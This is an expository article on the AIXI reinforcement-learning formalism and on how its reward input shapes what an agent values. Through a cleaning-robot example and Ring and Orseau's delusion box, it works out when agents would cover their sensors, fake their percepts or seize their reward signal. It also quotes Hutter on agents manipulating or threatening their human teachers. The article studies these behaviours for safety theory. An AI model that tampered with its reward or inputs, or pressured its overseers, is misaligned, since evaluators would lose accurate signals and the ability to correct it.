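# AIXI and the reward channel: what a special reward input assumes about an agent

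## Agents, environments and three places to define value

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and wrote a gentle introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to act well when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when nothing is known yet. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it as defined. Theorists use it because its definition fits on one line and is precise enough to prove things about. The current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt.

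AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent. Part of its input is a number, the reward, and it acts to maximise the sum of its rewards. Its learning method, Solomonoff induction, works on any stream of data, with or without rewards, so an agent could use it to learn about the world while pursuing something else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the reward input as a restriction, because AIXI models agents that maximise an external signal and decision theory allows many others. Since about 2011, several researchers have defined agents that pursue something other than reward.

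### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an *action* $a_t$, and the environment returns a *percept* $x_t$, which is everything the agent receives in that step. (Many newer papers write $e_t$ for the percept.) In AIXI, the percept $x_t = o_t r_t$ consists of an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$, which is a real number. Wyeth and Hutter treat the reward as optional.

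The *history* $h_t = a_1x_1a_2x_2\ldots a_tx_t$ is the full record of the agent's actions and percepts up to step $t$.

A *policy* is a rule, $a_{t+1} = \pi(h_t)$, that gives an action for every history, including histories that would never occur if the agent followed it. For example, a chess policy specifies a move even for positions that a player following it would always avoid.

An *environment* returns percepts in response to actions. We write $\nu(x_t \mid h_{t-1}a_t)$ for the probability of percept $x_t$ after history $h_{t-1}$ and action $a_t$, and reserve $\mu$ for the true environment. The environment includes even the agent's cameras and sensors, as well as any person who hands out rewards.

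Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the current state is enough to predict the next one (the Markov property), and often that the agent can see that state. Hutter assumes neither, so the next percept may depend on anything in the history. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with a browser implementation of these agents, describes the same environment using a hidden state, a transition rule that updates the state when the agent acts, and a percept rule that maps the state to what the agent receives. Since the agent has access only to the percepts, theorists usually drop the state and work with $\nu$.

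Hutter describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. The environment's hidden state, such as where the furniture stands or whether the floor is dirty, is stored on its work tape, so the agent can learn about it only through percepts.

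The *horizon* is the number of future steps that the agent counts when it plans. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, the horizon at step $k$ is $m - k + 1$. It can also be a constant. Hutter's example is a run of chess games in which the only reward is a 1 at the end of each won game. With a horizon of one step, the agent plays terribly because almost no single move brings a reward. It plays properly once the horizon is much longer than a game. Other definitions let the agent count all future steps but multiply the reward at step $t$ by a discount $\gamma_t$, with discounts that add up to a finite number.

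*Expected value* is the average worth of what may happen under a policy:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{h_m} \nu^{\pi}(h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

Here $\nu^{\pi}(h_m)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ produces the complete history $h_m$, and $U(h_m)$ is the number that the agent's definition assigns to that history. For AIXI, that number is $r_1 + \ldots + r_m$.

To find the best policy, the agent works backwards from the last step:

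$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_x \nu(x \mid ha)\,V(hax)$$

At the end of the agent's life, $V(h_m)$ equals $U(h_m)$. At every earlier history, the agent averages over percepts, which the environment determines, and takes the maximum over actions, which the agent chooses. The two operations must alternate in the order that actions and percepts occur, because a later action can depend on an earlier percept. Hutter assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite horizon, which guarantees that the averages and maxima exist.

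Reward appears nowhere in the recursion. It enters only through $U$, so the planning machinery works unchanged for an agent that values something else.

### The universal prior

An agent that knows $\mu$ can plan by putting it in place of $\nu$. A learning agent doesn't know $\mu$, so it needs an initial weighting of the possible environments. AIXI uses the *universal prior*, which Hutter adapted from Solomonoff's work on prediction.

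Every computable environment counts as a hypothesis. Concretely, a hypothesis is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. Its weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits:

$$\xi(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments start with a large advantage, but no computable environment starts with zero weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces the preference for the simplest hypothesis to Ockham, and the principle of keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence to Epicurus.

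AIXI learns by discarding every program that, given the actions actually taken, would have output percepts different from those observed. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

Suppose there were only three programs, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the total. If the shortest program outputs a sensor reading of 1 forever and the sensor then reads 0, that program is ruled out, and the shares of the other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3. The real prior is updated in the same way, but over infinitely many programs. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because each behaves like a mixture of deterministic ones.

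In AIXI, the programs must also output the rewards, because rewards are part of the percept. A program that gets every camera image right but one reward wrong is inconsistent with the history, just as it would be if it got an image wrong. AIXI therefore learns how rewards come about the same way it learns how doors open. It has no separate theory of the evaluator, and its prior doesn't distinguish the evaluator from the rest of the environment.

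For a sequence of bits from a computable source $\mu$, Solomonoff proved that the total expected squared error of $\xi$'s predictions over all time is below about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must approach zero. Hutter extends the convergence result to environments that respond to actions, but only for predictions along the path the agent actually takes. An agent that never opens a door, for example, collects no data about the room behind it. Hutter explicitly says that the result does not establish that the agent's behaviour converges to that of an agent that knew $\mu$ from the start.

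The prior depends on the programming language (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine), but changing the language shifts program lengths by at most a constant. Some programs also stop producing percepts partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. As a result, the probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. This shortfall is called *semimeasure loss*. For a reward sum, the convention is to count no reward after the stop, but for other kinds of value someone has to decide what a history that ends early is worth.

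Aslanides uses "universal prior" more loosely, for any prior that gives every hypothesis in some class a non-zero weight. Hutter's prior fixes both the class (everything computable) and the weights.

### Reward, history utility and world utility

The designer still has to specify $U$. The three main candidates in the literature are a marked part of the percept, $r(x)$; a function of the whole history, $u(h)$; and a function of the world's state, $u(s)$.

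With reward, an evaluator outside the agent assigns value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes this evaluator as either a human or a computer program. For its part in the evaluation, the agent only has to read the marked part of each percept, $r_t = r(x_t)$, and add up the rewards. Hutter's reason for the arrangement is control. Humans will eventually be part of the environment, and Hutter writes that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The arrangement is also very convenient, because the evaluator needs no formal description of the task and no knowledge of the agent's internals. It only has to send higher numbers when satisfied. But the agent's total depends on the numbers that arrive, so what the evaluator saw, meant or tried to send matters only if it changes those numbers.

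An agent with a *history utility* evaluates its own record of actions and percepts, using a function $u$ that is part of its definition and assigns a value to each history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) sets out a general framework of this kind, in which $u(h)$ lies between 0 and 1 for every finite history $h$ and the agent maximises a discounted sum of these values. A reward-maximiser is the special case where $u(h)$ returns the reward in the last percept. Other utility functions can take the agent's actions into account, so the same percept can be valued differently after different actions. No evaluator needs to send the agent a reward, but the designer has to specify in advance what makes a history good in terms of raw inputs and outputs, which for a robot with a camera include long strings of pixels.

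*World utility* attaches value to the condition of the world, whether or not the agent observes it. Again the agent does the computing. Everitt and Hutter define a reward agent and a world-utility agent side by side, for the simple case of a single action $a$:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} r\,B(r \mid s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{world}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

$B$ stands for the agent's beliefs about how likely action $a$ is to lead to state $s$ and how likely state $s$ is to yield reward $r$. Both agents can hold the same beliefs about the world. The reward agent averages the reward it would expect to receive in each state, while the other agent averages $u(s)$ and has no term for a received reward.

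The trouble with $u(s)$ is that $s$ sits on the environment's private tape. An agent can only apply $u$ to its own estimate of the state. Hibbard's way of doing this is to have the agent learn a model $q$ of the environment and then average over the model's possible internal states $z$, given the history:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

The left-hand side is again a function of the history, so once the model is fixed, world utility is formally a kind of history utility. An agent of this type has no more access to the world than AIXI has, but its designer specifies the function differently. A designer who wants clean floors writes a condition on floors, and the agent uses its learned model to work out which histories make clean floors likely.

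The ideal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is a utility function defined directly on the state of the environment, but if the agent has to learn its model of the environment, every error in the model becomes an error in the utility. Everitt and Hutter also worry that designers may not know how to write $u(s)$ if the agent represents states in a form they cannot read, as a neural network does. Using a reward signal avoids that problem.

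### A cleaning robot

A small example makes the three kinds of value easier to compare. A robot acts for $m$ steps in one room. Its entire percept is a reading of 1 or 0 from a sensor that monitors the floor. The robot can choose between two plans.

| Plan | Steps | Room | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 to $m$ | clean with probability 0.9, otherwise dirty | 1 if the room is clean, 0 if it is dirty |
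| Cover the sensor | 1 | dirty | 0 |
| Cover the sensor | 2 to $m$ | dirty | 1 |

Under the cleaning plan each step is independent, so in three steps the readings 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. Under the covering plan the readings are certain. The robot spends its first step on the cover, and from then on the sensor reads 1 over a dirty floor, whatever the robot does next. The robot knows all these probabilities from the start, so its choice involves no learning. The example also assumes that nobody inspects the room.

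For a reward agent, the reading is the reward. For a world-utility agent, let $u(s)$ be the number of steps, out of $m$, at which the room is clean. A history-utility agent can use any function of the record of actions and readings, and its designer has to specify which one.

The readings alone are not always enough to tell which plan the robot followed. Over ten steps, the covering plan always yields a 0 followed by nine 1s. The cleaning plan yields the same readings with probability 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. Even then, the two histories differ because they also record the actions, and the rooms are very different.

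Everitt and Hutter describe a similar case, in which a chess-playing agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and could alter its own sensors so that they always report the maximum. This is usually called *wireheading*, which means raising the measured value by altering the signal or the sensor instead of the thing it was meant to measure. The robot's version is deliberately crude, since covering the sensor takes exactly one step and always works. This keeps the arithmetic short and gives the robot about as strong an incentive to cover the sensor as it could have.

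## AIXI and its reward input

Hutter's construction starts with just the two Turing machines, the policy $p$ and the environment $q$, and no reward. Together they produce one sequence of actions and percepts, and nothing so far makes one machine the agent and the other its surroundings. Hutter points out this symmetry, then breaks it by splitting the percept into an observation and a reward and giving one of the machines the goal of maximising the reward.

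His reason is that humans should set the standard for the agent. The asymmetry concerns only which machine has to learn. People in the environment may study the agent's actions, and could even treat some of them as rewards, but the definition doesn't require this. The arrangement also doesn't prevent the agent from becoming more intelligent than whoever rewards it.

### From a known environment to AIXI

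Suppose first that the environment is a known, deterministic program $q$. Each policy $p$ then leads to exactly one future, and its value from step $k$ to the end of life is the sum of the rewards in that future:

$$V^{pq}_{km} = r(x_k) + \ldots + r(x_m)$$

The best policy is the one with the largest total reward from step 1 onward. If the actions, percepts and lifetime are all finite, there are only finitely many policies, so a computer with enough time could try them all. Hutter considers this unremarkable because knowing $q$ completely makes the problem trivial.

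Hutter's AIμ agent uses a known probability $\mu(q)$ for each program instead of a single known program. This covers both random environments and deterministic ones about which the agent has incomplete information. The value of a policy is the average of its reward sums across programs, weighted by $\mu(q)$. As the history grows, the average includes only programs that agree with it. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIμ's if $\mu$ is correct.

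AIXI is AIμ with the universal prior in place of $\mu$. In his 2012 overview, Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. At step $k$, it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

In the last sum, $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program $q$ on a sequence of actions. The sum adds up the weights of the programs whose output matches a complete sequence of percepts, from step 1 to step $m$. Part of that sequence has already happened, and the rest is one imagined future. A program whose output doesn't match the past percepts adds nothing to the sum for any imagined future, so AIXI learns from its past without a separate learning step.

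The term in square brackets is the value. It starts at $r_k$ because what the agent does now can't change past rewards. The formula treats rewards differently from observations only in this term.

The alternating sums and maxima are the planning recursion written out in full. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best current action instead of its value. The weights don't need to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action has the highest value.

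For example, suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, its percept is just a reward, and two programs still fit the history. Under the first program, which is 3 bits long, left gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives 0. Under the second, which is 4 bits long, left gives 0.5 and right gives 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the first has two thirds of the total.

With one step to live, left is worth 0.5 and right only 1/3, so AIXI presses left. With three steps to live, pressing left throughout is worth 1.5. Pressing right first reveals which program is correct. If it's the second, the agent keeps pressing right and collects 3. If it's the first, the agent has wasted a step and collects 1 from the other two. The average is about 1.67, so AIXI now presses right. (With two steps, the plans tie at 1.)

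AIXI's formula has no separate term for exploration or curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI progress beyond human level, describes this as an implicit solution to the problem of when to explore: AIXI explores when the information is likely to raise later rewards, and stops when it is sufficiently certain. It therefore has no reason to seek out facts that don't affect reward.

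### What the reward input assumes

AIXI's definition specifies which part of its input is the reward. AIXI has to learn what a camera image shows, but the function $r(x)$ is fixed from the start. If an evaluator says "that was badly done" into the microphone, AIXI receives the remark as an observation, which affects its behaviour only if it helps to predict the reward numbers.

Hutter assumes that reward is a number between 0 and some maximum $r_{\max}$, so everything the evaluator cares about has to fit on a single scale. If the robot cleans the floor but breaks a vase, someone has to decide how much the broken vase counts against the clean floor. The bound also means there is a highest possible reward signal, which a broken or covered sensor could send as easily as a working one.

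The lower limit of 0 on rewards serves a technical purpose in AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers programs up to a given length and computation time. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected future reward. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate, but uses only programs with a proof that their estimates are never too high. A program can always output 0 when no positive estimate is justified, but even 0 could be too high if negative rewards were allowed.

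AIXI judges a sequence of rewards by its sum. It values the rewards 1, 0, 1 the same as 0, 1, 1, and higher rewards later can make up for a terrible day. Maximizing the sum can fail when the agent's lifetime is infinite. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days can then take $l$ days of holiday, with a reward of 0 for each working day and 1 for each day off. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it alternated two days of work with four days off, its total reward would be only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should postpone the holiday. With an infinite lifetime, it postpones the holiday forever and gets no reward. Better learning wouldn't help, because AIμ, which knows the rules from the start, makes the same mistake.

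The environment has to keep supplying rewards. Every percept up to step $m$ contains one, so the agent receives a number, usually 0, even when the evaluator is absent. For a hypothesis with semimeasure loss, the missing rewards also count as 0. In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and a teacher's verdicts. The robot might work perfectly until its battery ran out and then never receive anything again, with no chance to learn from the mistake. Hutter concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in survival skills, as animals do, because a pure learner would not last long enough to acquire them.

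The agent doesn't know the task in advance and has to learn it through reward, which can be very slow. Suppose one action out of 65,536 earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and nothing about the right action makes it easy to guess. Whatever order an agent tries them in, there is an environment in which it fails 65,535 times before it finds the right one.

An agent can learn most of a task from its observations, but it still needs rewards to give it a reason to use what it learns. Hutter compares an agent that sees only questions and rewards with one that also sees correctly answered examples. The first has to learn the entire rule for answering from its rewards. The second can learn the rule from the examples and needs rewards only to discover that it should answer the questions by the same rule. That discovery takes a small, fixed amount of information, however complicated the rule is.

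AIXI values two worlds equally if they produce the same percepts, even if the floor is clean in one and filthy in the other. Events after step $m$ don't affect the value AIXI assigns either.

The last assumption is that the agent's own workings lie outside the environment. The environment can't read or write the policy's work tape, so the agent's actions can change what it perceives but not the rule it uses to choose them. This assumption comes from the two-machine model and would remain if the designer replaced the reward with a history utility. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this arrangement decoupled agency and develop an alternative in which the agent is part of the world it models. Genewein and colleagues add that none of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

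### The cleaning robot as a reward maximiser

The cleaning robot illustrates several of these assumptions. Its sensor reading is its reward, and it knows the probabilities, so it behaves as AIμ. Cleaning gives an expected reward of 0.9 per step, or $0.9m$ over the robot's life. Covering the sensor gives no reward on the first step and 1 on each step after that, or $m - 1$ in total.

| Lifetime $m$ | Clean | Cover the sensor |
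|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 100 | 90 | 99 |

Covering the sensor gives a higher total reward when $m - 1 > 0.9m$, or $m > 10$. The robot knows that the floor under the covered sensor is dirty, but the sum it maximizes includes only rewards, not the state of the floor.

If cleaning succeeds with probability $c$, the robot does better by covering the sensor once its lifetime $m$ exceeds $1/(1-c)$ steps. This threshold rises with $c$. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time covers the sensor only if it has more than 100 steps to live, and only a robot that always succeeds would prefer cleaning at every lifetime.

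AIXI wouldn't know at the start that the cover works. Suppose it gives a share $w$ of its belief to programs in which the covered sensor reads 1, and the rest to programs in which the sensor reads 0 from then on. Covering is then worth $w(m-1)$. At $m = 20$, AIXI covers the sensor only if $w$ is above 18/19, or about 95%. AIXI can therefore leave the sensor uncovered for a while because it is unsure what the sensor will read once covered, but it would lose this caution by learning more about how sensors work.

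In 2003, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He regarded this as a general problem with any intelligence superior to ours rather than a flaw in AIXI. He also wrote that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback" where there are no humans to manipulate and the reward serves the agent's survival. But he expected AIXI to avoid this because hacking would probably not help it survive in the long run, and he compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

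This argument holds only if the hack is dangerous. If covering the sensor shortened the robot's life from 20 steps to 18, the robot would earn 17 by covering it and 18 by cleaning, so it would clean. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, cleaning would earn 900, and the robot would cover the sensor even if that shortened its life by 90 steps. Hard drugs are a good comparison for a hack that ruins the agent's health, but taping over a sensor may not harm the robot at all.

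In 2012, Hutter again answered "likely no" to whether AIXI would take drugs, reasoning that an early death would leave little long-term reward. This time he also cited a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which formally studied survival in agents that can be modified. He offered no such reassurance about AIXI manipulating or threatening the teacher for more reward.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

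Hutter called AIXI the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but no agent, including AIXI, can do well in every environment. He showed this with two environments that differ only in the effect of the first action. In one, action 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action 1 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in collects a total reward of $m$, but one that doesn't know must choose before it has any evidence, and in one of the two environments its choice sends it to hell permanently. Tossing a coin would earn it $m/2$ on average in either environment, which is still far from $m$.

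Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But both deterministic choices in the heaven-and-hell example are also Pareto optimal, since each gains $m$ in one environment and loses $m$ in the other. Hutter presents Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

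Genewein and colleagues state a more informative property: no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. The *Legg-Hutter measure* turns this into a score for any policy. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed it in 2007 to formalise the idea that intelligence is the ability to perform well in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

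Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, with rewards scaled so that the totals stay bounded, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The measure gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because the measure averages the same quantity that AIXI maximises, with the same kind of weights.

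The measure therefore also depends on the reward input. In the cleaning robot's environment with $m = 20$, the covering policy has an expected total reward of 19 and the cleaning policy 18. The measure scales and weights both totals in the same way, so this environment adds more to the score of the policy that covers the sensor. An agent with a world utility would still get a score, but it would be based on rewards the agent isn't trying to obtain.

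Hutter also hoped for a long-run guarantee. He suggested counting wrong decisions along the path the agent actually takes, so going to hell counts as one mistake instead of $m$ lost rewards. This seems fair to an agent that had no information. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to fall to zero in every relevant environment. A later standard, *strong asymptotic optimality*, requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best still achievable from wherever it has ended up. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, meets this standard in all computable environments. AIXI may become confident enough to stop exploring before it discovers something better.

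The universal prior turned out to be a more serious problem. In 2003, Hutter thought that the choice of universal Turing machine, and so of programming language, would affect AIXI only slightly. This is reasonable for prediction, because a poor choice causes a limited number of errors and the data eventually correct it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that when an agent chooses actions, the errors need not be limited and the data may never correct them.

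"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows how to take any computable policy, however foolish, and construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives every computable environment some weight, but favors environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy and send it to "hell", where reward is zero forever, as soon as it deviates. Suppose the foolish policy earns 0.1 per step and deviating would really earn 1. If AIXI assigns hell a probability above 90%, it expects less reward from deviating than from obeying. Because it obeys, it never sees evidence that hell isn't real. The construction works as long as AIXI expects enough reward from the foolish policy that the risk of losing it outweighs the possible gain from deviating.

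The same paper undermines AIXI's other guarantees. Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. Legg-Hutter scores depend so heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine that Leike and Hutter call the measure entirely subjective. AIXI remains optimal with respect to its own prior, but that is reassuring only if there is reason to trust the prior. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate version of AIXI on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

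These results concern how well an agent can pursue reward when it doesn't know its environment, and none of them depends on where the rewards come from. The cleaning robot would make the same choice even with a perfect prior.

### The reward input in newer work

In the more than twenty years since AIXI was introduced, theorists have changed almost every part of it except the reward input. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts how much reward will follow each action it could take now, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't predict observations or plan ahead.

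The quantity it predicts is the *return*, a discounted sum of the next $H$ rewards:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps the return in the same range. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $H = 3$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.625. AIQI rounds this down to a fixed grid, for example to 0.6 on a grid of tenths.

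AIQI then writes past returns into its history, next to the actions they followed, and learns to predict the next return. It does this with a weighted mixture of predictors, much as AIXI uses a weighted mixture of environments. The return for the latest action depends on rewards that haven't arrived yet, so AIQI writes in a return only at every $N$th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. This ensures that the previous return is complete when AIQI has to predict a new one. AIQI also takes a random action with a small fixed probability, which keeps it exploring.

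Kim and Lee prove that a designer can bring AIQI arbitrarily close to strong asymptotic optimality by choosing its settings appropriately. The proof requires the mixture to contain a correct predictor of the returns that AIQI's own behaviour produces, a condition known as a *grain of truth*. This condition is demanding because that behaviour depends on the mixture. The guarantee also doesn't rule out disaster, since an agent that has already landed in hell counts as optimal if nothing better is achievable from there.

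AIQI's percept is still an observation together with a reward between 0 and 1, and AIQI arguably depends on the reward more than AIXI does. A designer could keep AIXI's model of the environment and assign a different value to the futures it predicts. AIQI has no such model and learns from completed returns, so any replacement for reward would have to be a number that the agent can calculate from its own history soon after acting. The true state of a floor wouldn't qualify if the sensor that observes it is covered, because the agent couldn't calculate that state from its history.

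Genewein and colleagues keep the AIXI model and describe the reward as another thing the agent learns about. They divide an environment into dynamics, which determine what happens and what the agent perceives, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each change of state and action. The agent knows neither, so it considers all computable combinations of the two and updates its beliefs as it receives percepts. They describe the reward signal as partial information about the task.

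AIXI tries to predict its reward input, not to find out what its evaluator wants. For the cleaning robot, "1 if the floor is clean" and "1 if the sensor reads 1" are two reward functions that agree until something covers the sensor. AIXI can be unsure which is correct, and if it leans towards the first, it will leave the sensor alone. But the two hypotheses differ only in the numbers they predict after the sensor is covered, which is the uncertainty that $w$ measured earlier. If the reading stays at 1, AIXI discards the clean-floor hypothesis and leaves the cover in place.

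## The delusion box: four agents that can alter their own inputs

The cleaning robot can tamper with its sensor in only one way. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered a far more flexible device, which lets an agent rewrite any percept before receiving it. They asked whether four kinds of agent would use it. One maximises reward, and the other three have no reward input. Ring and Orseau concluded that only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the device.

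### One template for many agents

Ring and Orseau define an agent by three functions. The utility function $u(h)$ assigns a number to every history. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much an agent choosing at step $t$ cares about utility at step $k$. The prior $\rho(q)$ is the agent's initial belief in each program $q$ that might be its environment. The agent takes the action that leads to the highest value, where

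$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_x \rho(x \mid ha)\,v_t(hax)$$

and $|h|$ is the number of steps in $h$. This is the planning recursion from before, except that utility now arrives at every step and not just at the end of the agent's life.

AIXI is one instance of this template. Its $u(h)$ returns the reward in the last percept, its $w(t,k)$ is 1 for the next $m$ steps and 0 after that, and its $\rho$ is the universal prior. The four agents learn and plan the same way and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

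| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in the last percept | the next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | all steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the percept correctly, otherwise 0 | the next $m$ steps, equally |
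| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the step $m$ steps ahead |

The knowledge seeker's utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history, so its utility rises as it rules out programs. Take the three programs from the earlier example, with weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. If they all predict the same reading after some action, that action rules out nothing and the utility stays at −7/32, or about −0.22. Suppose that after another action the first program predicts a 1 and the other two predict a 0. The reading will then leave a weight of either 4/32 or 3/32, and the expected utility is about −0.11, so the agent takes the second action.

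### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a *delusion box* between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment outputs a percept $x^e$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $x = d(x^e)$.

The agent chooses $d$ as part of each action, which consists of a program for the box to run and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The box initially passes every percept through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nothing there can respond to it.

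Adding the delusion box doesn't require a change to AIXI. The inner environment and the box together form one computable environment, so AIXI's hypotheses already include worlds with a box. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as their arguments require. This is a substantial assumption because AIXI can stop exploring too early, and a bad prior can keep it from ever trying a particular action.

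The cover on the cleaning robot's sensor is like a delusion box that can run only one program, "output 1". The full delusion box stands for the control that any real-world agent is likely to have over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors and the hardware that delivers its reward.

### The reward agent's threshold

A reward agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the reward per step it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

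Using the box is worth at least $p \cdot 1$ per step, even if the agent would get nothing in a world without one. Not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)\cdot 1$, which assumes that the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 1/2 if the agent expects no reward without the box, 2/3 if $\bar r = 0.5$, and about 0.91 at the cleaning robot's $\bar r = 0.9$. An agent that is doing well needs more confidence before it switches, but it doesn't need to be certain as long as $\bar r$ is below 1.

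Both estimates are biased against the box, so the agent may start using it well before this point. If it expects a reward of 0.5 per step from ordinary work whether or not the box exists, then $p > 1/2$ is enough, even if trying to use a nonexistent box would earn it nothing. If trying wouldn't lower its reward when there is no box, any probability above zero is enough.

The agent can program the delusion box to set the reward to 1 and pass the observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

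Aslanides built a demonstration of this in AIXIjs, his browser software. A reward agent searches a maze for a tile that gives a reward of 100 at a time. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept contains a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the second tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. After that, every action brings the same reward and the agent does nothing useful. Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate the argument, so it isn't independent evidence that agents in richer environments would find a way to alter their own inputs.

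### Goal seekers and predictors

The goal seeker has no reward input, but its goal is still a condition on percepts, and the box can produce any percepts it likes. Consider a chess agent whose goal is to see a victory message on a screen. Suppose that the shortest sequence of percepts that satisfies the goal takes $n^+$ steps, and that winning a real game takes $n$ steps. Each step of delay halves the value, so faking the message is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-n^+}$ and winning is worth $2^{-n}$. The agent uses the box once

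$$p > 2^{\,n^+-n}$$

If the fake takes 2 steps and the real win takes 10, a probability above 1/256 (about 0.4%) is enough to give the agent a reason to cheat. The agent has no reason to cheat if the real win is just as quick.

The history also records the programs the agent sent to the box, but this goal function depends only on percepts, so it gives the same value to a message from a real game and one the agent wrote itself. To fix this, Hibbard proposes calculating utility from a learned model of the environment, using the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

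The prediction seeker uses the box to make its percepts easy to predict. Ring and Orseau's argument starts from the number of errors a predictor makes while it learns. If each percept is a single bit, every error rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the predictor makes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors while learning an environment $q$. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, that limit is about 1,000 errors.

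However, the agent can use the box without knowing exactly which world it is in. Suppose all worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/1,024. By the same estimate, the agent needs to make only about 10 errors to become confident that there is a box. It can then program the box to output zeros forever and predict every one of them correctly.

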